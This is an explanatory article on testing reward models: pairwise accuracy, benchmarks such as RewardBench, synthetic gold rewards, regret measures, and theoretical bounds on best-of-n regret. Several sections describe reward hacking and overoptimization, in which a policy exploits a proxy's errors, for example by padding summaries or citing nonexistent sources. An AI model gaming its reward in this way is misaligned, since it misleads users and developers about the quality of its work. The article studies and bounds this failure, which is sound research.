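# Testing reward model accuracy against policy regret with a synthetic gold reward

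## Reward models, test accuracy and the problem of checking the test

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers train a reward model to predict those comparisons. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

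The reward model takes the place of human judges during that last step, so its mistakes can end up in the finished language model. Developers therefore test reward models before relying on them, usually by measuring how often the model picks the better of two responses. But high accuracy on this test may not lead to a better language model, and this is hard to check with human judges. Researchers have therefore used another model in place of human judgement, which lets them measure how much worse a language model does when it learns from an imperfect reward.

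### Learning a score from comparisons

Summarization is a good example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired labelers two short summaries of a Reddit post at a time and asked which was better. One post came from a young man nervous about his first date, a trip to the beach. One summary might mention the nerves and the first date, and another only the beach. Each choice between two summaries is a single data point, and the published dataset holds about 65,000 of them.

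The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small alteration. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common design, in which developers add a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the end of the text into a single score. What connects the score to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is then

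P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) averaged over all pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

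The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and the scores of two reward models are not on the same scale. "Chosen" means only that a response was the better of the two on offer, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong.

### Two ways of using the score

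The language model that generates the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The initial policy is the policy before anyone optimizes it against a reward model. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If n is 4 and the scores are 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first response.

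Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. In policy-gradient methods, the policy samples some responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the responses that score above a baseline more probable and the others less probable. If the baseline is the average of the same four scores, 0.425, the update raises the probability of the first response, which is 0.275 above it, and lowers that of the last, which is 0.225 below. The update follows the average of A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y and A, the "advantage", is the score minus the baseline. PPO, RLOO and GRPO, the most common algorithms in this literature, are variants of this method. They differ mainly in how they set the baseline and whether they limit the size of each step.

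Both methods move the distribution of responses away from that of the initial policy, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is usually used to measure how far. For an optimized policy P and an initial policy Q, it is the sum of P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over all responses y. Suppose a policy answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and training moves it to 90% "yes". The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.64 for n = 4 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000.

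Many training set-ups reduce the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues did so partly to stop the policy from collapsing onto a narrow range of outputs, and partly to keep it from writing text too unlike anything the reward model had seen in training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common set-up in which both responses in a training pair come from the initial policy. The reward model's training data then includes little of the kind of text that only a heavily optimized policy would write.

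If the policy moves far enough into that territory, the result may be overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that people care about stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a reward model might give extra credit for length because longer summaries in its training data tended to be more complete. At first the policy would write fuller summaries, which would please readers. Later it would pad them, which would keep raising the score but annoy readers.

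When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Optimizing lightly against an earlier reward model from the same project produced summaries that labelers liked better, but optimizing heavily produced worse ones.

### Pairwise accuracy

The standard test of a reward model has the same format as its training data. Someone assembles prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and the reward model scores both. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Here is a test with five pairs:

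| Pair | Score of the better response | Score of the worse response | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | yes |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | yes |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | no |
| 4 | 3.0 | −1.0 | yes |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | yes |

The model orders four of the five pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 80%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Pair 2, which the model gets right only narrowly, counts as much as pair 4, and the accuracy would still be 80% if the worse response in pair 3 had scored 7.2 instead of 0.9.

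*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a widely used public test of reward model accuracy. Its core sections contain 2,985 response pairs and cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents its successor, which has 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

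### Testing the test

A developer who takes the top reward model from such a leaderboard assumes that the leaderboard predicts how the model will perform in use. Malik and colleagues say a good benchmark should do this, so that people don't have to run the training to find out. Checking whether it does is called meta-evaluation, the evaluation of an evaluation method. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the spread of meta-evaluation in language technology to machine translation, where researchers have long assessed automatic quality metrics every year.

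To test a reward model benchmark, researchers rank several reward models by benchmark score. They then optimize the same initial policy against each model with the same settings, rank the resulting policies by quality, and check whether the two rankings agree.

The usual measure of agreement is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of reward models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five reward models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the benchmark and their policies rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports this correlation for both best-of-n and PPO.

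The Spearman correlation also fails to distinguish errors at the top of the ranking from errors at the bottom. It would have been 0.9 if only the first two models had traded places, or if only the last two had, but only the first swap would hurt someone who picks the top scorer.

Rankings of reward models by accuracy and by policy regret might disagree because models with the same accuracy can select different responses. Suppose people would rank four responses A, B, C, D, from best to worst. One reward model swaps C and D, and another swaps A and B. Each orders five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%, but when the policy samples these four responses, best-of-4 selects A with the first model and B with the second. The rankings might also disagree because a benchmark's responses are fixed in advance, while an optimizer favours whatever the reward model overrates, including responses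 that no benchmark contains.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a related objection to accuracy, which counts every wrong ordering as equally harmful even though some do no damage to policy-gradient training and some even help. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also warns that a higher RewardBench score does not necessarily lead to a better model after training. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar benchmark results. Training with one kept improving the policy, while training with the other severely degraded it.

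### Why human judges cannot easily settle it

The obvious way to run a meta-evaluation is to have people judge the finished policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained a copy of one language model on each reward model's preferences and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. They collected 12,190 votes over six days. They could afford to test only nine reward models, which is a small sample for a correlation. Even if benchmark and policy quality were unrelated, Spearman values from nine models would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.35.

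Training also takes a lot of compute and human labeling. Stiennon and colleagues used roughly 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day) for the reinforcement learning of their larger model, in addition to thousands of hours of labeling. Lambert estimates that a serious effort to collect human preference data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

Nobody knows how good the policies could have been. This is a deeper problem than sample size, and more money would do less to fix it. Measuring what a policy lost by learning from a reward model requires knowing how it would have turned out if it had learned from human preference itself, under the same settings. To find that out, people would have to score every response that the optimizer considers. Best-of-1,000 on a thousand prompts already takes a million judgements, and a training run needs new ones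 as the policy changes.

People also disagree about which output is better. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons, and Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on some older test sets to 60–70%. A single vote is a noisy measurement of whatever the "true" reward is, so measuring it accurately takes many votes.

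A bad policy is hard to interpret without that point of comparison. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) observe in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that judging the finished policy cannot separate the reward model's faults from the optimizer's. Training steps that are too large can produce a bad policy even with a good reward model. Optimization can also be so weak that the policy never changes enough to expose a bad reward model's errors.

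Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human judges by replacing them with a large reward model whose scores are treated as the truth. This model is the gold reward, and an imperfect reward model that a policy learns from in its place is a proxy reward model. An experimenter can use the gold reward to score as many responses as they like, and can also train a policy directly on it. The policy regret of a proxy-trained policy is how much less gold reward it earns than the policy trained on the gold reward. Experiments can then test whether a proxy that ranks more test pairs the same way as the gold reward leaves its policy with less regret, how much less, and whether the same would hold if people were the judges.

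## How a synthetic gold reward makes regret measurable

The experimenter first chooses a reward model to serve as the gold reward and freezes its weights. The rest is a meta-evaluation with gold rewards in place of human judgements:

1. Obtain several proxies that disagree with the gold reward to different degrees.
2. Label a test set of response pairs with the gold reward, and record how often each proxy orders the pairs the same way.
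3. Optimize the same initial policy separately against each proxy, with the same prompts and settings. For a baseline, optimize it against the gold reward too.
4. Sample responses from each finished policy and average their gold rewards.
5. Calculate each policy's regret and correlate it with the proxy's test accuracy.

The labels in step 2 have to come from the gold reward, even if the test set already has human labels, because the experiment will later grade the policies by the gold reward. RewardBench marks one response in each pair as better, but the gold reward may score the other one higher. Gold labels cost almost nothing, so the experimenter can also repeat the test many times. For many of their comparisons, Wen and colleagues drew 64 different test sets to see how much the correlation depends on which responses are in the test set.

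Even with the same settings in step 3, some proxies may push the policy harder than others. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change which response it picks. But in policy-gradient training with a KL penalty, multiplying the reward by ten shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as dividing the penalty by ten. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) puts all its reward models on the same scale before training.

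Best-of-n also samples every response from the unchanged initial policy, so one batch of N responses per prompt can be reused for every reward model and every n up to N. If the batch is sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the i-th response is the top scorer in a random draw of n responses with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold rewards with these weights gives an unbiased estimate of the expected gold reward under best-of-n. With N = 4 and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

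### Where the proxies come from

Researchers have obtained gold-proxy pairs in three ways, and each produces a different kind of error. In the design that Gao and colleagues introduced, a large gold model labels response pairs and the experimenter trains smaller proxies on the labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the difference in size is meant to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. Their gold model has 7 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 7 million and 1.3 billion.

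More recent versions are larger. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to get up to 300,000 training comparisons. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, built their own gold model by training a 32-billion-parameter language model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on other pairs labeled by this gold model.

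These proxies go wrong because they are too small to reproduce the gold reward or have seen too few of its labels. The experimenter can vary both, and can also add noise to the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments, because human annotators disagree about 25% of the time. Aouad and colleagues instead drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so the errors fall mostly on pairs with similar gold rewards. If the noise scale is 1, a pair whose gold rewards differ by 0.2 is mislabeled 45% of the time, and a pair whose rewards differ by 3 only 5% of the time. Uniform flipping mislabels both pairs equally often. People probably also make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, so the Bradley-Terry version seems more realistic.

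Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models of equal size, all from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, but they flipped a different share of the labels for each. They arranged the flips so that two datasets with, for example, 5% and 15% of their labels flipped would differ on 10% of the pairs. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies.

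Using each of the ten reward models as gold in turn, with the other nine as proxies, gives 90 gold-proxy pairs. This takes only ten optimized policies, because the policy optimized against a model is the baseline when that model is gold and a proxy-trained policy otherwise. The 90 pairs are not independent observations, since they all reuse the same ten models. Swapping which of two models is gold can change the regret but not the accuracy, because if the models agree on 80% of test pairs, each is 80% accurate when the other is gold.

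The errors in this design come from randomly flipped labels, which do less damage than one might expect. If people prefer response A to response B with probability p, flipping a share α of the labels changes the probability in the data to α + (1 − 2α)p. For p = 0.8 and α = 0.25 that is 0.65, so A is still preferred. With unlimited data, a reward model could learn the right order of every pair as long as α stayed below one half, but the data is limited, so the flips matter. The ten models also share an architecture and training texts, so they probably share blind spots that an experiment using one of them as gold can't detect. In additional experiments, Wen and colleagues kept the labels intact and varied either the size of the reward model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, or the share of the training data used, from a tenth to all of it.

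Other researchers take reward models that different developers have already trained and use an outside model as the gold reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* compares 13 such models, chosen for their wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and uses the reward model ArmoRM as gold. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 reward models on mathematics problems. They chose the reward model that gave the best results in best-of-64 as gold. Mathematics also let them use answer correctness as a second standard, which involves no reward model.

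The disagreements in these experiments come from real differences between the models in base model, training data and method. The experimenter therefore can't control how large a disagreement is and usually can't tell what caused it. A proxy may even disagree with the gold reward because the gold reward is wrong, which raises the question of whether such a model can stand in for human judgement.

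### From gold reward to regret

Write J(π) for the average gold reward of the responses that policy π produces, and π₀ for the initial policy. Wen and colleagues begin with a definition that limits how far the policy may move:

regret = [max J(π′) − J(π)] / [max J(π′) − min J(π′)].

The maximum and minimum are over all policies π′ whose KL divergence from π₀ is below a limit λ. The best policy within the limit has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. If the gold reward is 1.0 for the best policy, −0.6 for the worst and 0.8 for the proxy-trained policy, the proxy-trained policy's regret is 0.2/1.6 = 0.125.

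Nobody can compute this for a language model, because nobody can find the best and worst of all the policies within the limit. It is also hard to stop training at a chosen KL divergence. Wen and colleagues therefore replace the best possible policy with π*, the policy that results from optimizing π₀ against the gold reward with the same hyperparameters. They call the result the normalised drop ratio:

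NDR = [J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)].

Suppose the initial policy earns a gold reward of 0.2 and the gold-optimized policy earns 1.0. If the proxy-optimized policy earns 0.8, it has gained 0.6 out of a possible 0.8, so the NDR is 0.75. If it earns only 0.1, it is worse than the initial policy, and the NDR is −0.1/0.8 = −0.125.

Wen and colleagues call the NDR regret, although a higher value is better, so the positive correlation they report between accuracy and regret means that more accurate proxies lose less. Subtracting the NDR from 1 gives regret in the ordinary sense, which is 0.25 in the first example and 1.125 in the second.

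Rescaling the gold reward or adding a constant to it leaves the NDR unchanged, so results from different gold models can be averaged. But the NDR becomes unreliable if optimizing the gold reward itself raises it only slightly. If that gain is 0.05, an error of 0.02 in measuring J(π) changes the NDR by 0.4.

NDR can also exceed 1 in policy-gradient training, because π* is only the policy the optimizer reached in the time it had, and training on a proxy with the right kind of errors may produce a policy with a higher gold reward. In best-of-n with a shared batch, the maximum is 1 because no response in the batch can have a higher gold reward than the one the gold reward selects.

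The NDR is easy to confuse with the earlier normalised drop height, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In small simulated environments such as grids, they rescaled reward so that the worst policy earns 0 and the best earns 1. The drop height is the true reward at the end of optimization minus the highest true reward along the way. A policy whose true reward rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and stays there has a drop height of 0. If the reward instead rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.7, the drop height is −0.1, even though the policy finishes with more reward. The drop height therefore detects overoptimization but doesn't measure how much more reward the policy would have earned with a better reward model.

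Kim and colleagues plot the proxy's score and the gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence. Their "degree of overoptimization" is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve. It measures how much the proxy's score differs from the gold reward as optimization goes on, so it is not a measure of regret either.

### Regret from choosing the wrong reward model

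A developer with several reward models to choose from may care less about the gold-optimized policy, which is out of reach in practice, than about having picked the best model available. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* measures this with what can be called selection regret:

selection regret = 100 × (R_best − R_chosen)/R_best.

R_best is the largest gain in gold reward that any of the reward models produced, and R_chosen is the gain from the model with the top test score. If the best gain was 0.40 and the chosen model's was 0.30, the selection regret is 25%. Unlike the Spearman correlation, selection regret depends only on which model the test ranks first. A poor reward model can still have a selection regret of zero if none of the others produced a larger gain.

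Wen and colleagues use the mean reciprocal rank for a similar purpose. For each gold reward, they take the proxy with the highest accuracy and find where its policy ranks among all the proxy-trained policies. They then average the reciprocals of these ranks across the gold rewards. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 under three gold rewards would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. This score ignores how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one, except through its rank, so selection regret is more informative when the actual gains are known.

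### Counting wins instead of averaging scores

All the measures so far, apart from the mean reciprocal rank, depend on the size of the gold reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether they should. Reward models learn from comparisons, which show which response is better but not directly by how much. If one gold reward scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 1, 2 and 100, the two agree on every comparison but give very different averages.

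Sriraman and Block use the win rate instead. Draw one response y from the policy and one response y′ from the initial policy, and write r* for the gold reward. The win rate is

R(π) = P(r*(y) > r*(y′)) + ½ P(r*(y) = r*(y′)).

Win rates are measured against the initial policy, which has a win rate of 50% against itself. Win-rate regret is the win rate of a good comparison policy minus that of the policy under test. If best-of-n with the gold reward beats the initial policy 90% of the time and best-of-n with the proxy beats it 80% of the time, the win-rate regret is 10 percentage points.

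They define the proxy's error in the same spirit. For a reward r, let φ_r(y, y′) be 1 if y scores higher than y′, ½ if they tie, and 0 otherwise. The pairwise error is

ε = E|φ_proxy(y, y′) − φ_gold(y, y′)|,

where both responses come from the initial policy. A pair that the proxy and the gold reward order oppositely adds 1, and a pair on which only one of them has a tie adds ½. Without ties, ε is simply one minus the pairwise accuracy on such pairs. Accuracy on a public benchmark can be quite different, because the responses there usually come from other models.

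The drawback of the win rate is that it soon nears 100%. Without ties, the best of n responses under the gold reward beats a fresh response from the initial policy with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4, 99% for n = 99 and 99.9% for n = 999. Average gold reward may still be rising noticeably between the last two, but the win rate barely changes. Comparing policies with one another avoids part of this problem. Raychev and colleagues do so because their gold model only picks the better of two stories and gives no scores. They convert its choices into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. These ratings rank the policies, but alone they can't show how close a policy came to what training on the gold reward would have achieved.

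### Doing without the gold-optimized policy

Many studies don't train a policy on the gold reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* compares its 13 reward models by the increase in gold reward, without a gold-optimized policy as a baseline. This is enough to rank them. If the gold reward, initial policy and settings stay the same, J(π₀) and J(π*) are the same for every proxy, so the NDR is J(π) shifted and divided by a constant. As long as optimizing the gold reward increases it, both measures put the proxies in the same order and have the same Spearman correlation with accuracy.

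What remains unknown is how much any of them lost. In this invented example, the initial policy earns 0.2 and three proxies produce policies that earn 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7:

| Proxy | Final gold reward | NDR if the gold-optimized policy earns 0.72 | NDR if the gold-optimized policy earns 1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

Proxy C is the best choice in both cases. In one, it is nearly as good as the gold reward, so there is little point in looking for a better reward model. In the other, it misses two thirds of the possible gain. The baseline is also needed when the gold reward changes between comparisons, because a gain of 0.5 may be large under one gold model and small under another.

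In a best-of-n experiment, the baseline often needs no extra scoring. If the gold reward model has already scored the whole batch, the experimenter only has to look up the highest-scoring response to each prompt. In policy-gradient training, the baseline requires another full run in which the gold model scores every sample. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, that could take far more compute than a run with a small proxy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* includes such a baseline run, with ArmoRM as the gold reward.

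### What it costs

Replacing people with a model makes these experiments possible, but they still take a lot of computation. Wen and colleagues used best-of-1,280 on 2,733 prompts with ten reward models, which comes to 34,982,400 scored responses. If the reward models shared the same batch of responses, about 3.5 million distinct responses would be enough, each scored ten times. Kim and colleagues used 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems, so evaluating a single reward model took more than 500,000 model calls. Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500 on 1,000 prompts. Generating those responses and scoring them with the proxy and gold models took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU.

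Best-of-n needs far more responses to reach a higher KL divergence, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 1,280 responses to 12,500 raises it from about 6.2 to 8.4, and each further unit requires about 2.7 times as many responses. A divergence of 20 would take more than a billion responses per prompt.

Experimenters therefore use policy gradient methods to study heavier optimization. Policy gradient methods avoid the exponential growth but need a separate training run for each reward model, and preferably several, since runs with the same settings can produce different results. The main comparison in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* covers 13 reward models and four language models with three runs of each combination, or 156 training runs in total.

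## Theory: how much regret a given pairwise error allows

Theory can limit the regret from any proxy with a given pairwise error, wherever its mistakes fall, while an experiment with a gold reward measures the regret for only one proxy and one policy. For best-of-n, the limit on the lost win rate is roughly n times the error. A proxy that misorders one pair in a hundred is therefore fairly safe with 16 responses per prompt, but the limit offers no such assurance with 1,000.

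Sriraman and Block proved the main results in terms of their pairwise error ε and the win rate against the initial policy, where 50% means no improvement.

### Why best-of-n can multiply the error by n

Best-of-n returns one of the n responses it draws from the initial policy. If the policy writes a particular response 1% of the time, that response appears among 16 draws at most 16% of the time, so best-of-16 returns it at most 16% of the time. In general, best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely as it was under the initial policy.

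Now give each response y a disagreement rate d(y), the probability that the proxy and the gold reward disagree about whether y beats a fresh response from the initial policy. The average of d(y) over the initial policy's responses is ε, by definition. Best-of-n changes the mix of responses, but none has more than n times its original weight, so the average of d(y) is now at most nε. The proxy and the gold reward can only give a policy different win rates if they disagree about some of its comparisons. Writing R_gold and R_proxy for the two win rates,

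|R_gold(best-of-n) − R_proxy(best-of-n)| ≤ nε.

If the proxy has pairwise error ε and never gives two responses the same score, the response it scores highest out of n beats a fresh response with probability n/(n + 1) by the proxy's scores. By the gold reward's scores, that probability is at least n/(n + 1) − nε. Best-of-n with the gold reward wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time by those same scores, so the regret from using the proxy instead is at most nε.

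At ε = 0.01 and n = 16, that is 0.16, or 16 percentage points of win rate. At ε = 0.10, nε exceeds 1 once n passes 10, and since no policy can lose more than 100 points, the limit then guarantees nothing. The table gives the lowest win rate that n/(n + 1) − nε allows:

| n | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 57% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 81% | 45% | 0% |
| 16 | 78% | 14% | 0% |
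| 64 | 34% | 0% | 0% |

The guarantee is strongest when n is near 1/√ε − 1, which is 9 for ε = 0.01. When ε = 0.10, the guarantee stays below 50% for every n. The proxy must order more than 91.7% of pairs correctly (ε below 1/12) for the guarantee to rule out best-of-n making the policy worse.

The same law holds when a checker accepts or rejects answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that draws N answers and submits a random one from those the checker accepts. Wrong acceptances lower the system's success rate by at most N times the checker's false positive rate. With 16 attempts, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers therefore lowers the success rate by at most 16 percentage points.

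Reinforcement learning doesn't have this built-in cap. The policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). With β = 0.1, if one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For this reason, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, warn that a small prediction error on the initial policy's responses does not by itself control the value of the optimized policy. Sriraman and Block's inequality still covers such a policy if we replace nε with Mε plus the total probability the policy gives to responses in excess of M times their original probability. M can be any number from 1 up, but for a heavily optimized policy there may be no M that gives a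 useful limit.

### When good responses are rare

Best-of-n can also fail because none of the n responses is any good. To include this, Sriraman and Block compare best-of-n with an arbitrary good policy π*, which may write responses that the initial policy π₀ rarely writes. They measure the distance between the two by

E_M = Σ max(π*(y) − M·π₀(y), 0),

where the sum is over all responses. If E_M is zero, π* makes no response more than M times likelier than π₀ does. Suppose π* always answers a maths question correctly and π₀ does so 1% of the time, with the correct answers in the same proportions. Then E_M is 1 − M/100, which falls to zero at M = 100.

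Their proof splits the regret into steps, starting with a capped version of π* in which no response is more than M times as likely as under π₀:

1. Replacing π* with the capped version costs at most E_M of win rate.
2. Scoring the capped policy with the proxy instead of the gold reward changes its win rate by at most Mε, by the argument above.
3. Someone who knew the capped policy could imitate it by drawing n responses from π₀ and accepting each with a suitable probability. The imitation falls short by at most ½e^(−n/M), because sometimes none of the n is accepted. Best-of-n picks the highest proxy score from the same n responses, so by the proxy's scores it does at least as well as the imitation.
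4. Going back from the proxy to the gold reward costs at most nε.

Adding these up gives

regret ≤ E_M + (M + n)ε + ½e^(−n/M).

Sriraman and Block then set M = n/ln(1/ε) and state the result, up to a constant factor, as nε·ln(1/ε) + E_M. The first term is the regret from reward hacking, which grows with n, and the second is the regret from not finding good responses, which shrinks as n grows. The logarithm makes the first term larger than the proof requires. At ε = 0.01 and n = 16, it raises the term from 0.16 to 0.74, but all the terms in the sum other than E_M total only 0.20.

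In the maths example, the second term is large even with a perfect reward model. Best-of-16 finds a correct answer only 15% of the time, which gives it a win rate of 57%, against 99.5% for the policy that is always correct. Getting within 5 points of that policy takes 230 draws, however one chooses among them. But with n = 230, even an ε of 0.01 makes the first term useless. With an ε of 0.0001 and n = 921, the two terms add up to about 0.10.

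### A proxy with 90.5% accuracy that makes the policy worse

Here is an invented example of how large the regret can get. Suppose 5% of the initial policy's responses fool the proxy, perhaps because they cite sources that don't exist. The proxy ranks them above all other responses, while the gold reward ranks them below all others. The two agree on every other comparison.

The proxy gets a pair wrong only if exactly one of the two responses is bad, which happens with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Its accuracy is therefore 90.5%. But best-of-n returns a bad response whenever at least one of the n responses is bad, which has probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

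| n | Chance of returning a bad response | Win rate using the proxy | Win rate using the gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 66% | 80% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% | 89% |
| 16 | 56% | 43% | 94% |
| 64 | 96% | 7% | 98% |

The win rate rises until n = 4 and then falls, and from n = 13 the policy is worse than the unoptimized one. The standard accuracy test does not detect this overoptimization.

Another proxy with the same accuracy could cause almost no regret. It could order the best 69% of responses perfectly and rank the worst 31% below them in reverse order. This proxy also gets about 9.5% of pairs wrong, but its mistakes only matter if all n responses come from the worst 31%. With n = 16, that happens less than once in 100 million prompts. Real errors probably fall between these two cases. If they behave like random noise in the scores, theory can predict the regret rather than only bound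 it.

For the harmful kind of error, the actual regret grows with n, not just the limit. If 0.1% of responses are bad, ε is about 0.002 and the limit at n = 16 is 0.032. The actual regret is 0.015, about half the limit.

### No selection method can avoid the problem

Sriraman and Block prove that, in the worst case, no other way of using the proxy's scores does much better than taking the highest-scoring response. Their result covers any method that samples from the initial policy and looks at the proxy's scores, assuming that no single response has a noticeable probability of its own. For every ε below one half, there is a proxy with a pairwise error of at most ε, a gold reward and a comparison policy π* for which the method's regret is at least one sixth of the minimum of Mε + E_M over M. This matches their upper bound for best-of-n with a well-chosen n, apart from the constant and the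 logarithm.

The proof uses a proxy that gives every response the same score. This sounds like a proxy that any test would catch, but the maths example shows why it may not. If 1% of answers are correct, only about 2% of random pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer. The proxy ties on those pairs, which count as half an error each, so its pairwise error is just under 1%. Best-of-n with this proxy is no better than a random draw, with a win rate of 50% compared with 99.5% for the policy that is always correct. (The simpler limit of nε doesn't apply here because it assumed that the proxy has no ties.)

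The general result uses the fact that at least half of the initial policy's probability lies on responses that the method makes at most twice as likely. Sriraman and Block choose a set of these responses with total probability ε under the initial policy, and let the gold reward favour only that set. If ε is 0.01 and π* makes the set 20 times as likely, π* produces a good response 20% of the time and the method at most 2% of the time. The difference in win rate is half the gap between these rates, so at least 9 percentage points.

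A better method can remove the danger of drawing too many responses. Sriraman and Block propose returning a random response from the top 1/M of the batch by proxy score. No response becomes more than about M times likelier, however large the batch, so the loss from reward hacking stays near Mε. In the example with 5% bad responses, a random pick from the top quarter of a large batch wins 72.5% of the time, and drawing more responses doesn't lower that rate. M still has to suit the proxy, because with M = 16, four fifths of the top group would be bad responses.

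### Average reward needs a different kind of accuracy

These limits apply only to the win rate. Many experiments instead report average gold reward, and a small pairwise error does not limit how much of that reward a policy can lose. The simplest reason is that multiplying the gold reward by 1,000 multiplies the regret by 1,000 without changing any comparison.

Sriraman and Block prove a stronger version for rewards with no upper limit. Suppose the proxy gives its top score to a tenth of all responses. One in a hundred of these is worthless, and the rest are worth c. Since their scores are tied, a selection method can't use the scores to avoid the worthless ones. If it happens to favour them, it loses at least 1% of c compared with a policy that avoids them. The pairwise error is just under 0.001 whether c is 100 or a million.

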